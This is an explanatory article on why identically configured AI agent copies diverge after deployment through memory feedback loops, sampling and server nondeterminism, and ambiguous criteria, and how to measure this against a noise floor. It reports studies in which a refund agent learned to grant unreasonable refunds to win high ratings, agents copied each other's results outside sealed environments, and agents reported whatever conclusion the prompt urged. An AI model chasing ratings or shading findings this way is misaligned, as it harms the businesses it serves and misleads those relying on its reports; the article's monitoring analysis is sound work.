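# Why identically configured AI agents come to behave differently after deployment, and how comparing sites could detect it

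## What does it mean for identical agents to diverge?

An AI agent is a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to generate text) together with the software, instructions, tools and memory that let it carry out tasks. An organisation can run many copies of one agent, each serving its own site, such as a branch, customer or team. Together, the copies form a fleet. They start out identical, but some months later they may decide similar cases differently, even though nobody has changed the model, instructions or decision criteria. Divergence is the growth of that difference over time. There is little direct field evidence about it, and most of what researchers know comes from controlled experiments and simulations.

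### What stays fixed and what changes

OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* lists three parts of an agent: a model for reasoning, tools for actions such as looking up an order or sending a payment, and instructions for how it should behave. The organisation fixes all three at launch, along with the software that manages memory, and together these make up the agent's configuration. The model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine its responses, stay frozen while the agent works. Each copy's state does change, because it includes everything the copy has accumulated since launch, chiefly its notes and files.

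Luo, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Storage to Experience*, a survey of agent memory, write the agent's action at step t as a random draw:

a(t) ~ π( · | I, o(t), m(t))

Here I is the static instruction, o(t) is what the agent observes at time t, m(t) is what the software retrieves from memory at that time, and π is the model's rule for giving each possible action a probability. Two copies share π and I, and if both receive the same claim, they also share o(t). Their actions can then differ only because random sampling picked different actions or because the software retrieved different memories.

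### The memory cycle

When an agent at a refund desk reads a claim, its software searches the memory for notes on similar claims and adds them to the model's input along with the instructions. The agent approves or refuses the claim, then writes a short note on what happened, perhaps with the customer's rating, and the software stores the note. When the next similar claim arrives, the software retrieves that note and includes it in the input the agent uses to decide.

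Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, which introduces a test suite for long-running agents named AgingBench, put the writing half of this cycle into one line:

M(t+1) = U(M(t), H(t); θ)

The letter t now counts sessions. M(t) is the memory at session t, and H(t) is the dialogue of that session. The write function U combines the two into M(t+1), the memory with which the next session begins. θ stands for the settings of U: the model that writes the notes, its prompts and, in some systems, a word limit.

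The memory update U seldom just adds a line to a file. It may also summarise, merge or delete entries. In *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, Du (2026) describes a customer-support agent that condenses hundreds of returns into a general rule about who qualifies for a replacement, though nobody at the company wrote that rule. Du also points out that an agent's decisions determine what it writes down, and what it has written shapes its later decisions, so one bad entry can affect many steps.

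In a fleet, all copies share U and θ and start with empty memories. The first differences must therefore come from H(t), which contains the local customers' words, the local cases and the copy's own partly random replies. After that, M(t) differs too, and two copies can form different memories of the same request.

Commercial products already work this way. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes memories kept as files, with an organisation-wide store that can be read-only and a writable store for each user. A company that gave every branch its own writable store would have one M(t) per branch. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) describes a scheduled process called "dreaming", which reviews past sessions and reorganises the memories, either automatically or after a person approves the changes. Dreaming can also pool lessons across agents, which should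 shrink the differences between copies but can also spread one site's mistaken lesson to all the others.

### Two branches and one toaster

Suppose a household goods retailer puts a copy of its refund agent in each of its forty branches. Under the same written criteria, every copy must refund any faulty item returned within 30 days, refund a faulty item returned later if the customer's request is reasonable, and pass claims above £200 to the branch manager.

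The copies in Leeds and Bristol each make a sound decision on their first late claim. In Leeds, a man who had been in hospital claims for a broken kettle on day 38. The copy approves the claim, the man gives the top rating, and the copy notes that a late return with an explanation ended well. In Bristol, a customer claims on day 50 for a frying pan ruined by metal utensils and offers no explanation. The copy refuses, the manager says this was right, and the copy notes that the 30-day limit matters at this branch.

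Four months later, each branch receives the same claim from a customer who had been travelling and returned a toaster that had stopped working on day 36. The Leeds copy retrieves its note about the kettle and approves the claim, while the Bristol copy retrieves its note about the frying pan and refuses it. Each then writes a note about the toaster, so when the next late claim arrives, Leeds will have two notes that favour approval and Bristol will have two that favour refusal.

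Experiments support the separate steps of this explanation. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) calls agents' tendency to repeat what they did in similar stored cases "experience following", and finds that errors in those cases spread in the same way. In *More Memory, Worse Agents*, Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) describe a longer route for errors, in which an agent draws a general lesson from a case, acts on it, and draws the lesson again from the result. The error can then outlast the record that first contained it.

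The closest experiment to the refund desk is a simulation in *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025). A customer-service agent worked for 100 rounds while other language-model agents played the customers and scored its replies. Every ten rounds, the researchers gave it ten test queries. Its behaviour held steady until round 60, when it collapsed. The researchers used the logs to trace the collapse to an unreasonable refund that the agent had granted between rounds 50 and 60. The refund had received a high rating, and the agent went on to treat refunds as the way to get high ratings. In a companion test, the researchers gave seven models hand-written memories of past successes and failures. Several leading models chose actions that matched past success but harmed the user or the company in more than 60% of cases, while none of the seven ever did so without memory.

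Shao and colleagues followed only one agent in the refund run, so they did not compare copies, and their simulated customers are weak evidence of how often real customers would trigger this. Still, the agent's behavior changed after a single incident with one customer, and a second copy that never met that customer would not have had such a note to learn from.

### Drift, divergence and their look-alikes

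If the Leeds branch pays out more refunds than the Bristol branch, several quite different things may have happened.

| Term | Meaning | At the refund desk |
|---|---|---|
| Drift | One copy's behaviour changes over time on the same cases | The Leeds copy refused the toaster in March and approves it in July |
| Divergence | The difference between copies grows over time on the same cases | Leeds and Bristol agreed on 95 of 100 test claims at launch and agree on 70 in July |
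| Common drift | All copies change together | All forty copies become generous with late claims, because customers everywhere reward refunds |
| Random variation | Answers differ although the memory and the case are the same | The Leeds copy, run twice on the toaster with the same notes, approves once and refuses once |
| Change in case mix | The cases change and the agent does not | Leeds approves more refunds in January because more of the goods that come back are faulty |

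Copies can drift without diverging if they all change in the same way. Comparing the forty copies with each other wouldn't reveal that kind of drift, so the retailer would also need a reference outside the fleet that doesn't change, such as a copy that keeps its launch configuration and an empty memory. Divergence, however, requires at least one copy to drift. Drift doesn't have to make a copy worse, although *Agent Drift* (2026) uses the term for worsening performance. The paper's projected 42% fall in task success comes from a simulation, not from agents in the field.

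Case mix is the easiest of these to mistake for drift. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) ran an email agent on one mailbox from the energy company Enron, containing 1,867 messages from January 2000 to August 2001. Safety violations, such as leaks of private information, mounted over the months, but they also mounted for an agent with no memory. Enron was heading for collapse, and its mail had become heavier and more sensitive. When the researchers tested saved snapshots of the memory with a fixed set of requests, they found that memory also caused a rise in violations, across several kinds of memory system. The running total alone could not separate the two effects.

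Random variation needs a different check. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (Dong, Thorburn and colleagues, 2026) measures a rule's ambiguity by how much its readers disagree about particular cases. If x̄ is the average probability of a "yes" across readers, the score for a case is 4x̄(1 − x̄). It runs from 0, when every reader is certain of the same answer, to 1, when the average probability is one half. The score is the sum of the indecision within each reader and the disagreement between readers.

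The same arithmetic works for copies. Suppose each of the forty copies approves the toaster half the time at launch. The average is 0.5 and the score is 1, all of it from indecision within each copy. By July, twenty copies always approve and twenty always refuse. The average and score are unchanged, but now the whole score comes from disagreement between branches. One answer per branch would probably show a roughly even split on both dates, so detecting the change requires asking each copy the same question several times. The difference that randomness alone produces between copies, before any memory exists, is the noise floor, and a claim of divergence requires a difference larger than that.

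### Why the same criteria do not settle the matter

Neither branch broke a rule over the toaster. The criteria said "reasonable", and each copy had a defensible reading of the word.

Such words leave considerable room for interpretation. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) took 56 rules from Anthropic's published principles for its Claude models and asked five other models whether responses in real conversations complied. For 20 of the rules, at least one of the five disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. Dong and colleagues cite a similar result from Clifford and colleagues, who found that different executors of one set of principles agreed only 73% of the time.

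He and colleagues' panel consisted of five different models, though, and copies of a single model should agree more often than that. Another part of their experiment is closer to a fleet. They added a few words to the prompt telling each model to read a rule either narrowly or broadly, and in some conversations this changed the same model's verdict on the same rule and conversation. A note in memory that the 30-day limit matters at this branch also reaches the model as words in its prompt, so it seems likely to work in much the same way, except that nobody at head office chose it.

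Courts have long had this problem, and He and colleagues borrow from their remedies. Rewriting a rule until different interpreters agree on it helps. Prescribing a method of interpretation also helps, but much more for some rules than for others. Courts also follow precedent, and higher courts review lower ones. In a fleet with separate memories, each branch builds up its own precedents, but nothing reconciles them as a higher court would.

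The retailer could leave its agents less room to diverge by replacing "reasonable" with a list of every exception. Taken far enough, though, tighter wording would also remove the reason for using an agent. OpenAI recommends agents for work that fixed rules handle badly, and names refund approval as an example because it calls for judgement.

### Local adaptation

Some differences between branches are desirable. Suppose that a faulty batch of kettles went only to Leeds, and that the Leeds copy has noted that this model tends to fail in its sixth week. If it now approves late claims for those kettles and the Bristol copy, whose branch never stocked them, does not, the criteria are working as intended. Dong and colleagues make the general point that vague rules can adapt to circumstances their drafters did not foresee, but can also be used to justify arbitrary decisions.

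Suppose instead that the Leeds copy approves late claims because refunds bring high ratings. The two scenarios could look identical on a monthly chart. To tell them apart, the retailer has to know whether the cases at the two branches were alike, which notes the copy retrieved when it decided, and what head office meant "reasonable" to cover. The last is a question of policy that measuring the agents cannot answer. Customer ratings are a particularly poor guide, since they cause the problem in the second scenario.

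It also helps to ask where a lesson should apply. The fact about the kettles is local only because the kettles themselves are local. If the Leeds agent had instead learned that people in hospital cannot return goods on time, that lesson would apply in every branch, and the Bristol agent would be the one that needed correcting.

### What a launch test examines

Before launch, testers examine a copy with an empty memory. Four months later, the copy that handles claims has the same weights and criteria, but it also has a memory that the testers never examined. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US standards agency NIST, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) draw on three workshops and a review of 87 papers. They conclude that organisations need to keep testing AI systems after deployment, and that the methods and even the vocabulary for doing so are immature.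 Repeated tests can still miss a failure. Testing Shao and colleagues' agent at launch and every ten rounds up to round 50 would have shown no sign of the collapse at round 60. And once the memories of the Leeds and Bristol copies differ, a good result in Leeds is weak evidence of how the Bristol copy behaves.

The same gap can mislead an investigation. If the Bristol customer complains about her toaster and head office tries to reproduce the refusal with a fresh copy, that copy may well approve the refund. The engineers need the Bristol copy's memory from the day of the decision, which they will have only if the system keeps earlier versions of that copy's notes.

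## How much do copies differ before they have any memories?

Two copies of the refund agent with empty memories can give different answers to the same toaster claim. The retailer needs to measure this noise floor before it attributes differences between copies to memory. The available measurements come from controlled experiments on test questions, programming tasks and shared datasets, not from deployed fleets.

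### Random choice of words

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token it could write next, and the software picks one. A setting called temperature controls how it picks. At temperature 1, the software picks at random using the model's probabilities unchanged. Lower settings favour the most likely tokens, and at zero the software always picks the most likely one. If "approve" has a probability of 60% and "refuse" 40%, two copies at temperature 1 will disagree 48% of the time. At temperature zero, both should always approve.

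In practice, temperature zero doesn't guarantee identical outputs. Nicholson (2026), in *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, sent identical prompts 20 or 30 times to two small models, gpt-4o-mini and llama3.1-8b, and divided the number of distinct answers by the number of runs. At temperature 0.7, the result was 0.99 for both models, so nearly every run produced a new text. At zero, it fell to 0.24 for gpt-4o-mini and 0.09 for llama3.1-8b, or roughly seven and three distinct texts in 30 runs instead of one. Two texts count as distinct if a single word differs, so these figures are a poor guide to how often a decision would change. Swapping a few words of the prompt for synonyms raised gpt-4o-mini's figure at zero from 0.24 to 0.57. This matters at a refund desk because customers describe the same problem, such as a broken toaster, in different words.

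### Rounding and busy servers

The variation at temperature zero starts with rounding. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add them can change the result. On an ordinary computer, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, traced the variation in a model's calculations to server load. A server processes several customers' requests together as a batch, and it splits up the sums in whatever way is fastest for a batch of that size. When the server is busy, batches are larger, so it groups the sums differently and the last digits change. The same set of requests would always give the same results, but no customer controls what the others send. Engineers had often blamed the graphics chips that run the models, because these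 do many calculations at once and may finish them in an unpredictable order. The lab showed that this explanation is mostly wrong by repeating one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on such a chip and getting exactly the same result every time.

To measure the effect, the engineers sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to an open model, Qwen3-235B, at temperature zero. They got 80 distinct outputs, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 began to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The engineers then rewrote the operations that add up long lists of numbers, so that the way the numbers were grouped no longer depended on the size of the batch. After that, all 1,000 outputs were identical. The change also made the model slower. In a speed test on a smaller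 model, the fastest version of the fix took 42 seconds for work that normally took 26.

LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes the same approach in SGLang, a program for running models. An organisation with its own servers can therefore remove most of this variation, but a customer of a commercial host depends on what the host offers. The fix makes answers repeatable only when the input is identical, so if a second customer words the toaster claim differently, the model may still reach another decision.

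### Different hosts

The forty branches might not all use the same servers. When anyone can download a model's weights, several companies can host it, each with its own chips and software.

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, tested how much the hardware alone matters. They ran four small models at temperature zero on 12 set-ups, which combined two types of graphics chip, two or four chips, and three batch sizes. Accuracy varied most for a reasoning model, which writes out long working before it answers. On competition mathematics problems, its accuracy had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the set-ups when the chips used BF16, a common 16-bit number format. On MATH500, a different mathematics test, the standard deviation was about 1 point. For models without long reasoning, it was about 2 points on the competition problems. With more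 precise 32-bit numbers, the variation almost disappeared.

In one pair of runs, the answers diverged at a word where the model's top two choices had similar probabilities. The model gave "know" 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run, and "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64% in the other.

Yuan and colleagues did not compare commercial hosts, which may also differ in software and number format, so the gap between two real providers could be larger or smaller than the one they measured. If the Leeds copy always runs on one host and the Bristol copy on another, a gap of any size will look like a difference between the branches, and repeating the test will not remove it. The retailer would first have to check that both hosts serve the same model.

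### How one word redirects a chain of reasoning

A difference in the last digit of a sum can affect a refund because each token a model writes becomes part of the input for all later tokens.

Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, followed this process in a small reasoning model. They slightly changed the numerical form of a prompt, ran the original and changed versions at temperature zero, and compared the model's internal numbers as it wrote. In about 90% of pairs, both runs began with the same words. At first the difference appeared only in the internal numbers, where it sometimes shrank. Then it changed the choice of one token, and the distance between the runs' internal numbers grew quickly before levelling off. This distance grew in jumps rather than along the smooth exponential curve of textbook chaos, so "chaos" fits only loosely.

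Jaca and colleagues also limited how many previous tokens the model could use. With a window of medium length, the changed prompt dropped out of the window before it had altered any token, so the two runs never diverged. These results come from one model with 1.5 billion parameters, far smaller than those behind commercial agents.

Larger models working as agents show the same sensitivity. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs of coding agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. They combined three models with two kinds of agent software and two temperature settings, and ran each combination ten times. In one pair of runs at temperature zero, the agent wrote the same 93 tokens about a change to the web framework Django. In one run, it then continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class", looked in a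 single file, and put its change in the wrong place. In the other, it continued with "Let me check the Django source code", searched the whole directory, and solved the problem.

Across the full set of problems, the same agent's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between its worst and best runs. Setting the temperature to zero did not reduce the variation.

Results on single problems varied much more than the totals. An agent based on the model DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of the problems on an average attempt. Over five attempts, it solved 52.9% at least once but only 15.5% every time, so its results were mixed on 37.4%. For an agent based on Devstral-2, a stronger model, the figure was 27.1%. Similarly, the Leeds and Bristol branches could report almost equal approval rates every month even if many of their customers would have received a different answer on a second try.

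### Many agents, one dataset

Refund criteria that include the word "reasonable" resemble research questions, which a competent analyst can often answer in several ways. Neither has automatic tests like those that determine what counts as a solution to a programming problem.

In *Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents*, Gao and Xiao (2026) gave 150 copies of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code the same six questions and the same ten years of trading data on SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500 share index. The agents had to estimate how six features of the market had changed per year. Each agent worked in a sealed environment because agents in trial runs without one had found and copied each other's results. Gao and Xiao's *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) gives the full results. The spread below is the width of the range that holds the middle half of the estimates.

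| What the agents estimated | Spread (percentage points a year) | Most influential choice, and the share of the variation it explains |
|---|---|---|
| Quoted spread (gap between the best buying and selling prices) | 0.43 | Logarithms or plain values, 88% |
| Volatility | 0.54 | Logarithms or plain values, 21% |
| Market efficiency (how closely prices follow a random walk) | 2.43 | Absolute or signed values, 17% |
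| Realised spread (what a dealer keeps after prices have moved) | 5.28 | How to weight trades, 14% |
| Price impact (how far a trade moves the price) | 10.34 | Type of measure, 62% |
| Trading volume | 10.69 | Dollars or shares, 95% |

The instructions did not say whether to measure trading volume in dollars or shares, and this ambiguity caused nearly all the disagreement. 90 agents measured dollars and found growth of about 6.1% a year, while 60 counted shares and found a fall of about 4.6% a year. Both answers were defensible, since fewer shares changed hands at higher prices. Among agents that made the same choice, the spread was at most 0.25 points.

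These 150 agents ran on two models, 100 on Sonnet 4.6 and 50 on Opus 4.6, so they were not all copies of one configuration. To measure market efficiency, 87% of the Sonnet agents chose autocorrelation, while every Opus agent chose the variance ratio. A fleet on a single model would probably have varied less. When Gao and Xiao repeated the first stage with 35 agents on two OpenAI models, 34 of the agents counted shares, and the spread on volume fell to 1.7 points. Those agents agreed because they shared a habit, so their agreement doesn't show that shares are the better measure.

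In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to a fleet of true copies. They asked Claude Code, running on one model, and OpenAI's agent Codex, running on another, whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. Each agent ran 20 times with no memory of earlier runs. The runs differed greatly in method, with one Claude Code run producing 14 estimates and another 107. The runs' conclusions differed much less, and only 10% of the Claude Code runs found support for the hypothesis. When the researchers told the agent to look for supporting results, 90% of the runs reported support, although the estimates hardly changed.

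*Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) also found that prompts strongly affect agents' conclusions. The share of runs that found support for the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher, depending on the dataset, when the researchers urged the agent in the prompt to search for support than when they described the hypothesis as implausible. Across nearly 5,000 runs on three datasets, even analyses that passed a check for soundness reached opposite conclusions. The researchers varied both the model and the prompt on purpose, so the total spread is much larger than a noise floor.

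Gao and Xiao tried two ways to get their agents to agree. First, two other agents reviewed each report in writing, and the original agent revised it. 42% of the agents changed a measure, but the spread changed by less than 11% on every question because the revisions went in different directions. The researchers then showed each agent the five highest-rated reports. Where agents settled on the same kind of measure and their estimates converged, the spread within that group fell by 80% to 99%.

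The agents seem to have copied these reports without weighing them. On trading volume, 87% of the agents that had measured dollars switched to shares, while 68% of those that had counted shares switched to dollars. *150 Claude Code Agents Got the Same Data. They Produced Different Results*, Ciprian's blog summary of the first paper, reports that the overall spread on market efficiency more than doubled. Some of the top reports had introduced a new variant of the measure, and the agents adopted it inconsistently. So examples moved the agents more consistently than criticism did, and a past case in a copy's memory is also an example.

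### Calculating the noise floor

For a yes-or-no decision, the noise floor follows from simple arithmetic. If a fresh copy approves a claim with probability p, two fresh copies will disagree about it with probability

2p(1 − p)

The probability that two copies disagree on a claim is 0 if every copy always approves it, 0.18 if each copy approves it with probability p = 0.9, and 0.5 if p = 0.5. Averaging this probability over a probe set, a fixed list of test cases that every copy receives, gives the share of cases on which two copies should disagree by chance.

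If 90 of the retailer's 100 test claims are clear-cut and ten are toss-ups, the Leeds and Bristol copies will disagree on five claims on average at launch, and on between two and eight in about 98% of comparisons. Chance would therefore produce agreement on about 95 claims at launch, but agreement on only 70 in July must have another cause, because the toss-ups can account for at most ten of the 30 disagreements.

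Without memory, disagreement between the branches should not grow over time. Each copy starts every claim from the same configuration, so an odd refusal on Monday does not affect Tuesday's claims. The rapid separation that Jaca and colleagues observed happens within one chain of reasoning and ends with it. If disagreement rises over several months, either something must have carried over from one claim to the next, or something outside the copies must have changed, such as a host's servers or software.

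Repeated runs make the noise easier to see past. If the retailer puts one claim to two copies n times each and compares their approval rates, the standard deviation of the chance difference between the rates is

√(2p(1 − p)/n)

When two outcomes are equally likely, the standard error of the difference between two copies' rates is 0.14 with 25 runs per copy and 0.07 with 100. Small differences therefore take many runs to detect. Bjarnason and colleagues calculated that, at the typical level of noise in their experiment, an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point difference between two agents requires about nine full runs of each, and a 1-point difference requires 36.

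Averaging helps the retailer's engineers more than its customers, who each get a single decision, and it does not remove a fixed difference between hosts. The retailer should therefore measure its noise floor with empty memories on the hosts its branches use, at both busy and quiet hours. It cannot use a figure from these experiments, because none of them measured how often an agent decides the same short case, such as a refund, differently.

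## Why can the same feedback loop, started twice, end in different places?

If a copy has no memory, its odd decisions average out over a few hundred claims. A copy that consults its own records is in a feedback loop, so an early accident can keep affecting its later decisions. A process is path dependent if its end point depends on such accidents as well as on its rules and starting conditions.

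Only some feedback loops are path dependent. Others bring copies back together after they drift apart, or lead every copy to the same mistake. The evidence on which loops behave in which way comes from theorems, simulations and one large experiment on people choosing music. None of it involves language-model agents, but it shows what to look for in them.

### An urn with two balls

The standard model of path dependence is the Pólya urn. The urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball. At each step, you draw a ball at random and return it with another ball of the same colour.

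The first draw is equally likely to be red or blue. If it is red, the urn now holds two red balls and one blue, so the chance of red on the second draw is 2/3. The chance of three reds in a row is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/4. Two reds and a blue can come in three orders, each with a chance of 1/12, so their total chance is also 1/4. The chances of one red and of no reds are 1/4 each too. After any number of draws, every possible number of reds is equally likely, so in the long run the share of red balls is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The long-run shares of red in two urns that started out identical will differ by 1/3 on average.

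By contrast, if two people each toss a fair coin 1,000 times, their shares of heads will differ by less than two percentage points on average, and that average difference shrinks as they toss more.

The share of red balls has no tendency to return to one half. If it is 70% now, its expected value after the next draw is still 70%. But later draws move the share less. Adding one red ball to the two-ball urn raises the share from 50% to 67%, while adding one to an urn with 50 balls of each colour raises it by only half a point. The share therefore settles close to where the early draws left it. After a single red draw from the two-ball urn, the chance that red ends up in the majority is three in four.

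Those early draws matter less when there are more balls at the start. With *a* balls of each colour at the start, the standard deviation of the final share is 1/(2√(2*a* + 1)).

| Balls of each colour at the start | Standard deviation of the final red share (percentage points) | Average difference between two urns (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29 | 33 |
| 5 | 15 | 17 |
| 50 | 5 | 6 |
| 500 | 1.6 | 1.8 |

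At the refund desk, a red ball could stand for a copy's note that it approved a late claim, and a blue ball for a note that it refused one. Copies that start with empty memories are like the urn with two balls. If the retailer instead gave all forty copies the same 100 worked examples at launch, half of them approvals, about two-thirds of the copies would end up within five points of an even split. In the urn model, this narrower spread is permanent, even after thousands of new notes outnumber the original hundred.

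A starting stock of examples has two limitations. The urn gives every ball the same chance of being drawn, while an agent's software looks for notes that resemble the current case, so 100 examples about kettles may do little for a claim about a sofa. The stock also passes on its own errors. With 90 approvals and 10 refusals, the copies' approval rates would settle around 90%, with a standard deviation of only three points, even if head office wanted a different rate.

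### Police who record crime where they are sent

Predictive policing programs use records of past crime to decide where to send officers, and the crimes those officers record feed the next prediction. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, showed that a simple version of this loop is a Pólya urn. Each day, one officer visits either region A or region B, chosen at random in proportion to the number of incidents on file for each. If the officer discovers a crime, that region's count rises by one. Visiting a region corresponds to drawing a ball from the urn, and recording a crime corresponds to adding one.

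If crime is equally common in both regions, the long-run share of visits each region gets is random, and the spread of that share depends only on the records the program started with. Two police forces could install the same program with the same few records and end up with very different patrols, even though every record in both systems was accurate.

The result changes if the crime rates differ even slightly. Suppose a visit to A turns up a crime 10% of the time and a visit to B 11%. Patrols allocated in proportion to crime would go to B on 52% of days, but in the long run the program, with probability 1, sends the officer only to B. Every copy of the program makes the same mistake. This is common drift, and only evidence from outside the loop, such as a survey of victims, would reveal it.

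Convergence can be very slow, however. In this urn, the number of records for A grows roughly as the number for B raised to the power 10/11, so B pulls ahead slowly. If each region starts with one record, about a third of copies would still favour A after 1,500 recorded incidents. A comparison at that stage would show the copies disagreeing, even though the theorem implies that they will all eventually converge to the same result.

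Ensign and colleagues also ran simulations based on drug-crime records from Oakland, California, using estimates of drug use in each region as the true crime rates. The region with the most records started with 609 incidents, and the next with 379. Based on the drug-use estimates, the first region should have received 57% of patrols, but over 1,000 simulated days the urn moved towards sending every patrol there. The researchers also simulated PredPol, a commercial program then used by police in Los Angeles and other American cities. Over 300 runs of one year each, its patrol rates "fluctuate wildly over different runs". Copies of PredPol therefore differed from one another, whereas copies of the urn made the same error. A year may have been too short for the PredPol runs to reach a common end point.

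Residents also report crimes, regardless of where officers patrol. In the model, giving these reports any weight makes every copy eventually settle at the same share of patrols instead of a random one. That share can still be wrong. When residents' reports and officers' discoveries have equal weight, the formula gives the busier Oakland region about 60% of patrols instead of the correct 57%. At a refund desk, the equivalent of a resident's report is evidence that arrives regardless of what the copy decides, such as a manager's review of randomly chosen claims. Customer ratings don't qualify, because they depend on whether the copy approved the claim.

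Ensign and colleagues corrected the remaining error by filtering the data the program learned from. If officers spend 90% of their days in region A, the filter discards 90% of the crimes they discover there and 10% of those they discover in B. This cancels the effect of sending officers to A more often. With the filter, both the urn and PredPol fluctuated around the correct shares, although PredPol's results remained noisy. Ensign and colleagues assume that officers and residents record crime at its true rate everywhere. Real crime records are more skewed, and they warn that the filter might fail on such data.

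### When retraining brings copies back together

When crime rates are equal, the policing loop preserves whatever gap early chance events open between two copies, while other loops shrink it. The best-known theorem on the subject concerns prediction models that an organisation repeatedly retrains on new data.

A bank's forecast that a borrower will default can lead it to charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call such forecasts performative, because they influence what they predict. When the bank retrains its model, it uses data that the previous model helped to produce:

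θ(t+1) = the θ that minimises the average of ℓ(z; θ), for data z drawn from D(θ(t))

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, and θ(t) for their values after t rounds of retraining. D(θ) is the distribution of data that results from using the model with parameters θ. The loss ℓ measures how badly the model predicts a data point z. A model is stable if retraining it on the data it produces leaves it unchanged.

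Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable model, whatever the starting model, if

ε < γ/β

The number ε measures how strongly the model affects its data. If the parameters of two models are a distance d apart, the data they produce differ by at most εd in earth mover's distance. This is the least effort needed to reshape one distribution into the other, as if both were piles of earth. β limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change as the model or the data change. γ is the minimum curvature of the loss. When γ is large, the loss rises steeply on every side of its lowest point, so a small change in the data cannot move that point far. The condition therefore requires the model's effect on its data to be weak compared with how firmly the data determine the best model.

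The proof applies directly to a pair of copies. One round of retraining multiplies the distance between two models by at most εβ/γ. If that factor is 1/2, ten rounds reduce the initial distance to less than a thousandth of its size.

An example adapted from the paper shows this with a biased coin. A model forecasts the chance of heads, and the forecast changes that chance. The true chance is 70% plus a quarter of the amount by which the forecast exceeds 50%. One copy of the model starts with a forecast of 50% and another with 90%, so their coins land heads 70% and 80% of the time. After retraining, the copies forecast 70% and 80%, which changes the true chances to 75% and 77.5%. Each retraining narrows the gap between the forecasts, from 40 points to 10 and then to 2.5, and both copies approach 76.7%.

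The stable forecast isn't necessarily the best one. In this example, a forecast of 90% would have a lower average squared error, because it would push the coin towards heads and make the outcome easier to predict. Copies may therefore converge on a poor answer.

When the feedback is strong, the outcome depends on its direction. If the coin lands tails whenever the forecast is at least 50%, and heads otherwise, retraining makes the forecast swing between 0% and 100% forever. Copies that started at 40% and 60% always swing in opposite directions. If the rule is reversed, so that the coin lands heads whenever the forecast is at least 50%, the copy that started at 40% settles at 0% and the other settles at 100%. Both are stable and predict perfectly, so there would be no sign of a problem in either copy's own results.

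Later work has changed the theorem's conditions but has not ruled out different endpoints. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, restates the theorem and notes that retraining is not guaranteed to converge if any of the theorem's assumptions fails. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) replaces the requirement that the loss be bowl-shaped, which neural networks rarely satisfy, with a different assumption about how data respond to the model.

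In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) make no assumption about how the data respond to the model. Their theorem covers "no regret" learning methods, whose average loss approaches that of the best fixed model chosen in hindsight. If the organisation keeps all the models the method produces and picks one at random for each prediction, the mixture becomes stable, meaning that no single model would have done better on the data the mixture produces.

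For the coin that always contradicts the forecast, retraining on only the latest round makes the forecasts swing forever, while retraining on the whole history brings them close to 50%. For the coin that always follows the forecast, using the whole history makes no difference. Forecasts of 0% and 100% are both stable, so two copies can satisfy the theorem and still end up at opposite extremes.

The convergence theorem has two further limits for a fleet of agents. First, it assumes that a given model always produces the same data, which may not be true across sites. If the Bristol coin has a base of 60% instead of 70%, the Bristol copy settles at 63.3% and the Leeds copy at 76.7%, wherever each of them began. This gap comes from local conditions rather than early accidents, although feedback has widened it from 10 points to 13. Second, the theorem concerns parameters that a training procedure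 adjusts to minimise a loss. The retailer's agents have frozen parameters and a changing collection of written notes, and nobody has shown that adding a note satisfies the theorem's conditions. Even so, the theorem suggests a useful measurement, whether a gap between two copies grows or shrinks after each update to their memories.

### One music chart, run eight times

*Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) tested whether a hit song would be a hit again if history were rerun, which nobody can do outside a laboratory. The researchers built a website, Music Lab, where visitors could listen to, rate and download 48 songs by unknown bands. Over two experiments, 14,341 people took part, most of them recruited through a website for teenagers.

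In each experiment, the researchers randomly assigned about a fifth of the visitors to an independent group, who saw only the names of the bands and songs. They divided the rest at random among eight "worlds" of about 700 people each. These visitors also saw how often earlier visitors to their own world had downloaded each song, so earlier choices could influence later ones. The worlds had the same songs, the same rules and similar visitors, and every count started at zero.

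To measure how far the worlds diverged, the researchers calculated each song's share of all downloads in each world. They then took the difference in that share between every pair of worlds and averaged it over all pairs and songs. To find the noise floor, they randomly split the independent group in half 1,000 times and measured the difference between the halves in the same way. In both experiments, the worlds differed from one another significantly more than the halves did.

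Quality still affected how songs did in the worlds. Songs that did well in the independent group rarely did very badly there, and songs that did badly in the independent group rarely did extremely well. Salganik and colleagues write that almost "any other result is possible".

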